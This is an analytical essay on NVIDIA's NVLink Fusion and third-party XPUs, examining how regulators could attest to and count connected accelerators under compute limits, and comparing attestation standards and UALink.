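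For XPUs, NVIDIA supplies the NVLink chiplet, a small, finished die that goes into the same package as the XPU's own dies. According to NVIDIA, the XPU's dies exchange data with the chiplet over UCIe, an open standard for links between dies, and the chiplet translates this into NVLink. Adopters can also buy the switches, copper cabling and rack design. In August 2026 NVIDIA added NVHBM, memory with a built-in NVIDIA memory controller, so an XPU could have NVIDIA technology in its memory as well as its network connection.

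NVIDIA's terms have loosened since the launch. At first it showed only two configurations, one with its own GPUs and a custom CPU, the other with its own CPUs and a custom accelerator. CRN's *Nvidia Reveals Offering To Build Semi-Custom AI Systems With Hyperscalers* (2025) reported that an NVIDIA director called these "a starting point." The Next Platform's *Nvidia Licenses NVLink Memory Ports To CPU And Accelerator Makers* concluded that nobody could combine a custom CPU with a custom accelerator. ServeTheHome thought the restriction came from licensing, because the CPU plays no part in NVLink traffic between accelerators.

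By December 2025 NVIDIA was offering that combination too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Why Nvidia just poured $2 billion into AI ASIC competitor Marvell* (2026), the remaining condition is that every platform must include at least one NVIDIA product, which can be a CPU, a GPU or a switch.

In a domain of XPUs, the NVIDIA parts hardest to avoid are the chiplet and the switches. TrendForce, citing TechPowerUp, reported that NVIDIA keeps control of the layers that manage and physically transmit NVLink traffic, and that other companies' hardware needs a license to use its switch chips. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion Tapped for Future AWS Trainium4 Deployments* pointed out that NVIDIA could sell chiplets and switches into racks where the CPUs, accelerators and network adapters all come from other companies.

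The chip designer Marvell may be an exception. In March 2026 it announced that it would provide "NVLink Fusion compatible scale-up networking," but it did not specify whether this includes a switch (Marvell, 2026). A Marvell switch would need its own signing key and reference values before a verifier could use it to count anything.

### Adopters in December 2026

Several companies have announced chips for NVLink Fusion, but none of the announcements describes one that customers can already use.

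| Company | Product | Plan | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Trainium4 XPU | Large systems in NVIDIA's rack design | Production expected from the second half of 2027 |
| d-Matrix | Raptor XPU | Racks for running finished models | Planned |
| Rebellions | Rebel R200 XPU | Racks for SK Telecom's data center in South Korea | Planned |
| Fujitsu | MONAKA-X CPU | FugakuNEXT supercomputer, with NVIDIA GPUs | Planned |
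| Intel | x86 CPUs | Direct connection to NVIDIA GPUs | Planned |
| Qualcomm | Data center CPU | Racks with NVIDIA GPUs | Announced in 2025, current status unclear |
| MediaTek, Marvell, Alchip | Design services | Custom XPUs for large customers | Services available, no shipped XPU announced |

AWS's chief executive gave the Trainium4 date on December 1 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). The newest adopter is Rebellions, a South Korean company whose agreement NVIDIA announced in November. Qualcomm was among the first to sign up, but it is not on the partner list that NVIDIA published in September with the news about d-Matrix.

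Other companies help partners design or manufacture chips. Samsung's chip-making business joined NVLink Fusion in October 2025, followed by the CPU designers Arm in November and SiFive in January 2026. NVIDIA has also invested $2 billion in Marvell and $3.5 billion in MediaTek, which both design XPUs for other companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia pours $3.5 billion into MediaTek*. Gibson (2026) reported in *Nvidia and MediaTek build AI edge-to-cloud platforms* that MediaTek will offer NVLink Fusion to cloud providers and developers of frontier models. Some AI developers could therefore have their own chips on NVLink within a few years.

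### Which combinations NVIDIA offers

The simplest arrangement for a regulator pairs another company's CPU with NVIDIA GPUs, an option NVIDIA has offered from the start. Every accelerator in the domain is still an NVIDIA GPU, so the keys, reference values, control plane and count stay the same. Only the evidence about the CPU has to come from a different maker.

Two GPUs in different partitions may still be able to exchange data through the memory of a CPU they share. NVIDIA's *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion* (2025), a set of conference slides, shows two GPUs attached to each custom CPU, with access to all of its memory. To rule this out, a verifier would need signed evidence from the Fujitsu or Intel CPU of its settings. Intel's may be easier to check, since NVIDIA's documented procedure for Blackwell already combines GPU reports with measurements from Intel CPUs.

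NVIDIA also offers domains made entirely of XPUs. Its December 2025 announcement about Trainium4 describes up to 72 custom chips, all connected to each other through the Vera Rubin switch tray. d-Matrix also plans a domain of this kind.

It is less clear whether GPUs and XPUs can share a domain. NVIDIA's 2025 launch post described "NVIDIA plus semi-custom ASIC hybrid infrastructure" (an ASIC is a chip designed for a particular purpose). Tom's Hardware also described other companies' accelerators communicating with NVIDIA GPUs over NVLink. But NVIDIA's slides label each accelerator position "Rubin/XPU," which probably means the whole rack uses one or the other. NVIDIA's current product page offers XPUs and GPUs "in the same data center," and its announcement about d-Matrix describes XPU racks working alongside GPU racks.

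For now, customers can probably mix GPUs and XPUs in one building but not in one domain. I see no obvious technical barrier to mixed domains, because the chiplet is supposed to give XPUs the same access to NVLink as NVIDIA's own chips. The slides also show NVIDIA's communication library with one component for GPUs and another for XPUs. A rule meant to last several years should therefore cover mixed domains.

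| | Custom CPU, NVIDIA GPUs | XPUs only | GPUs and XPUs in one domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered in December 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not clearly |
| Likely issuer of the accelerator's key | NVIDIA | XPU maker, perhaps with NVIDIA for the chiplet | NVIDIA for GPUs, as in the previous column for XPUs |
| Likely publisher of reference values | NVIDIA, and the CPU maker for the CPU | NVIDIA for switches and chiplets, XPU maker for the rest | NVIDIA and every XPU maker |
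| What a switch could identify | GPU | Chiplet | GPU or chiplet |
| Control plane | NVIDIA's | NVIDIA's, with the XPU maker's driver | Probably the same as for XPUs only |
| Counting against a limit | GPU packages | Needs a definition for XPUs | Needs a way to add unlike chips |

### The chip behind the chiplet

An XPU package could have at least two identities. NVIDIA would be the natural one to issue the chiplet's key, since it makes the chiplet and, according to its slides, supplies its firmware. The XPU's maker would issue the key for the compute dies. NVIDIA has not documented whether the chiplet has a signing key.

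A switch chip exchanges data with the chiplet, never directly with the compute dies. NVIDIA says that everything specific to NVLink stays inside the chiplet, while the XPU gets a standard interface. A switch's signed list of 72 neighbors could therefore be a list of 72 NVIDIA chiplets, with no information about who made the chips behind them or how powerful those chips are.

The XPU's maker could fix part of this at the factory. When it assembles a package, it could sign a certificate containing the chiplet's identifier, the compute dies' identifiers and the XPU's model. A verifier could then look up each chiplet in the switch's list. For stronger assurance, the chiplet and the compute dies could check each other's keys whenever the package starts, and the chiplet could include the result in its signed report. This would also detect a die that was replaced later, but NVIDIA and every XPU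 maker would have to agree on how to do it.

XPUs also make it harder to prove that nothing is missing from the count. Accounting for every switch port works for NVIDIA GPUs because each port leads to exactly one GPU. But two XPU packages might share a chiplet, or an XPU might have a second fast network that leads to another rack. The signed reports from the NVLink switches would look the same whether or not either was true.

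Honest designers have little reason to build a second network. ServeTheHome remarked that it would be odd for AWS to connect accelerators within a rack using both NVLink and a rival type of switch. A dishonest designer would need NVIDIA's chiplets and a special chip that takes years to develop and costs a great deal. The danger is probably greatest when a maker adds extra links for an ordinary commercial purpose and nobody tells the regulator. Asking each XPU maker to list all of its chip's external links, and having outside experts examine a sample, would reduce that danger considerably.

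### Who configures a domain of XPUs

In NVIDIA's slides, XPUs use the same control plane as GPUs, and it runs on the switch tray. On the compute tray, the XPU's maker supplies the driver, and the NVL Bridge Library appears to connect that driver to the chiplet.

Tom's Hardware's *Alchip responds to report that Nvidia is reportedly keeping prized NVLink tech* (2025) covered a complaint about this arrangement. According to the trade newspaper DigiTimes, a source at Alchip, which designs chips for other companies, warned that NVIDIA could block a customer's product by denying access to parts of NVLink. The Tom's Hardware article said partners can get everything hardware-related, but NVIDIA controls the software that starts and configures the links. Alchip responded that it wholeheartedly supported NVLink Fusion but did not address the software.

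Running the same control software in every NVLink domain would help a verifier, although it bothers NVIDIA's partners. Experts would have to examine only one program, and NVIDIA would have to add a signed list of members only once. It is unclear how long this will last, because NVIDIA tells adopters that they can use "as little or much of the platform as they want," and a company as large as AWS might eventually want its own control software.

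Partitions could also be harder to verify. An XPU needs an equivalent of the partition settings that Fabric Manager programs into GPUs, and these could be in the chiplet or the driver. If they are in the chiplet, NVIDIA's firmware could sign them. If they are in the driver, the XPU maker's code would help enforce the partition, so a verifier would need evidence about that code too.

### Seventy-two XPUs under a limit of 72 GPUs

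Suppose a country adopts the rule "no NVLink domain may join more than 72 GPUs." A company then installs a rack of 72 XPUs with Vera Rubin switch trays. Each XPU package has two compute dies and a peak speed of 1,000 trillion operations per second in BF16, compared with 2,500 trillion for a GPU in the GB200 NVL72. These XPU figures are invented but plausible for a modest accelerator.

The verifier first checks the switches. If each XPU has as many links as a Rubin GPU, each of the rack's 36 switch chips reports 72 connected ports, as it would in a full rack of GPUs. The verifier then asks for the chiplets' identities and the makers' certificates, which show that 72 packages of one XPU model are connected to those ports. So far the evidence could be as good as it is for GPUs, but the rule doesn't specify what to do with it.

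| Reading of the rule | Size of the domain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPUs only | 0 | Outside the rule |
| Accelerator packages | 72 | Exactly at the limit |
| Compute dies | 144 | Twice the limit |
| Computing power, in GB200 GPUs | About 29 | Well under the limit |

The company's lawyers would presumably choose the first reading. Counting packages closes that loophole, and it is the only reading in the table a verifier could check mostly from switch ports. But it counts a weak XPU the same as a powerful one. If the maker later replaced these XPUs with a model five times as fast, the domain would have the computing power of 144 GB200 GPUs and still count as 72.

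Converting everything to computing power, which seems fairer, gives results that depend heavily on the measure. According to Haranas, AWS expects Trainium4 to have ten times the computing speed of Trainium3 in FP4, a 4-bit number format, five times the memory bandwidth and twice the memory capacity. A domain of 72 Trainium4 chips would therefore equal 720 Trainium3 chips by FP4 speed, 360 by memory bandwidth or 144 by memory capacity. FP4 speed is most relevant to running a compressed model, while memory capacity limits model size.

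Two separate limits would probably work best. One would cap the number of accelerator packages an owner can join over NVLink, and the regulator could check it against the switch reports. The other would cap total computing power, using a public table that rates each model of GPU and XPU. Someone other than the maker should measure the ratings, since a maker whose customers face a limit has a reason to publish low ones.

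This would also work for a mixed domain. A rack with 36 of these XPUs and 36 GPUs as fast as those in the GB200 would have 72 packages and the computing power of about 50 such GPUs. Under a rule that counted only GPUs, the rack would count as 36, and the owner could double the size of the domain without breaking the rule.

The rule should also define a domain by its links, not by how programs access memory. NVIDIA lets XPU makers choose whether all of a chip's processing units, or only its DMA engines (which copy data in bulk), can directly access other XPUs' memory. A definition based on direct access by processing units might miss XPUs that use only DMA engines, even though they would exchange data over the same links.

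Other methods of telling GPUs from XPUs are unreliable. NVIDIA's specifications give an XPU and a Rubin GPU the same NVLink bandwidth, now 3 TB/s and previously 3.6 TB/s, so a bandwidth test couldn't distinguish them. An inspector on site would find similar racks too. NVIDIA's *How XPUs Meet a World-Class AI Factory* advertises that XPU and GPU systems can share floor space, power, cooling and management systems, so an operator can decide late which chips to install. An operator could declare a row of modest XPUs and replace them with GPU racks a year later without changing the building, and satellite images wouldn't show the difference.

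### Common evidence and its limits

NVLink Fusion could make it easier to count accelerators from companies that have invested little in attestation. If each switch chip signed a list of its connected ports, a regulator could count a startup's XPUs in use on NVLink even if they had no root of trust, because the evidence would come from NVIDIA's hardware. The regulator might have no signed evidence at all if the same XPUs used their maker's own network. The switches wouldn't prove which XPU was connected to each port, but that may not matter for a limit on the number of packages.

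Having chips from more than one maker could also make reports harder to forge. Someone who stole the key that NVIDIA uses to certify its devices could invent both the GPUs and the switch chips in a false report. To invent a link between a switch and an XPU, they would also need the XPU maker's key.

That protection depends on the XPU having its own information about its links, but all its information about NVLink normally comes through NVIDIA's chiplet. To get around this, each XPU could test its connections by writing a random number into the memory of every other XPU it can reach, then signing the answers. A domain of 72 XPUs has 2,556 pairs, which would take very little time to test over NVLink. The test uses ordinary reads and writes, so NVIDIA wouldn't have to change the chiplet. However, it would find only XPUs in the same partition, and the verifier would have to trust the XPU's firmware.

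Trust in that firmware is the main new problem, because AWS will both design Trainium4 and run the data centers that use it. With NVIDIA GPUs, the company that certifies the chip is at least not the owner under inspection. AWS would presumably issue the keys, write the firmware and publish the reference values for its own Trainium4 machines, so it could sign reference values for firmware that reports whatever AWS wants. A regulator couldn't count those reports as independent evidence, even if AWS is honest. Evidence from NVIDIA's chiplets and switches would therefore be more valuable in a Trainium4 rack than in a rack of NVIDIA GPUs.

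NVIDIA is not a complete outsider, because it sells AWS large numbers of GPUs and has invested in Marvell, which helps develop AWS's Trainium chips. A regulator should therefore be cautious about treating signatures from AWS, Marvell and NVIDIA as three independent confirmations.

Under a treaty, inspectors might care more about a company's nationality than its business ties. In South Korea, Rebellions plans to supply the chips and SK Telecom plans to run them, with support from a government ministry. Inspectors from a rival country might regard all three as one side and give more weight to evidence from NVIDIA's switches. For a data center in the United States, the same inspectors might distrust NVIDIA and welcome evidence from a chip designed in another country.

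On balance, NVLink Fusion should help count connected accelerators, as long as the switches remain NVIDIA's and NVIDIA adds a signed list of ports. But it makes it harder to know what those accelerators can do.

### How far shared standards would help

Verifiers will need to check devices from many makers without a new program for each. In Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) terms, NVIDIA is both the endorser of its networking devices, meaning it vouches for them, and the provider of their reference values. A rack of XPUs would have two or more companies in each role. Four standards or shared designs could make this manageable, but each covers only part of the problem.

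The GB200's switch trays return signed measurements using SPDM, a protocol that lets a verifier request evidence from any supporting device in the same way. SPDM doesn't define an entry for NVLink neighbors, so two makers could describe the same link in different forms. It also lets a device hold more than one certificate chain. On the ConnectX-9 network adapter, for example, customers can install their own chains in spare slots beside NVIDIA's. A regulator could use such a slot to recognize a device it had inspected, even if it later lost confidence in the maker's root key. Requiring a spare slot in XPUs and chiplets too would be useful.

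CoRIM, a common file format for reference values, is still unfinished. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* warns that its files follow an early draft and may change. NVIDIA also uses more than one format for its own products. According to IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, NVIDIA's public service in 2025 had CoRIM files only for the ConnectX-7 adapter and used an older format, SWID, for GPUs and switches. A programmer could easily convert between formats, but getting every XPU maker to publish complete values for every firmware version would be much harder.

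Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into their products, developed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. It could help small XPU makers most, because they could measure firmware and protect a signing key without designing their own root of trust. Outside experts can read the design, which they can't do with most roots of trust. They would still have to trust that the factory built what the design describes, and each maker would still certify its own chips. NVIDIA doesn't list Caliptra among the parts of NVLink Fusion, so an XPU may well reach the market without it.

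The attestation specification from the Open Compute Foundation, whose members share data center designs, comes closer to what a regulator needs. It sets requirements for measuring configuration data that affects security, as well as firmware. NVLink partition settings seem to qualify, since they keep one customer's data away from another's. If NVIDIA and the XPU makers agreed, they could include partition settings in signed evidence for commercial reasons, even without a regulatory requirement.

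### Attestation on UALink

AMD, Intel and Broadcom back UALink, an open alternative to NVLink that can connect up to 1,024 accelerators. Its security layer, UALinkSec, encrypts and authenticates all traffic between the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *UALink has Nvidia's NVLink in the crosshairs*. Secure-IC's *UALinkSec ENGINE* lists protection against devices inserted into a link as one of its uses. *Securing UALink in AI clusters with UALinkSec-compliant IP* (Dingee, 2026) describes the first module that follows the specification, which the chip-design company Synopsys introduced in March.

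UALinkSec protects links but doesn't provide domain attestation. It uses AES-GCM, in which both ends of a link share a secret key. As with TLS, either end could have forged a message, so the messages prove nothing to an outsider. A regulator would still need signed reports that list the accelerators connected to each switch.

UALink may have an advantage in verifying partitions, which it calls Virtual Pods. Switch settings separate the pods, so a signed copy of those settings might be enough to verify them, whereas on NVLink a verifier also needs the GPUs' settings. Outside experts could also check the open specification to see exactly how the devices identify each other. But switches could come from several makers, each with its own root key and reference values, and a domain would be only as trustworthy as its least reliable switch. Regulators also have less to test so far. At the end of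 March 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that UALink had not yet appeared in production hardware, while NVIDIA's Hopper servers already had signed switch reports that could list the connected GPUs.
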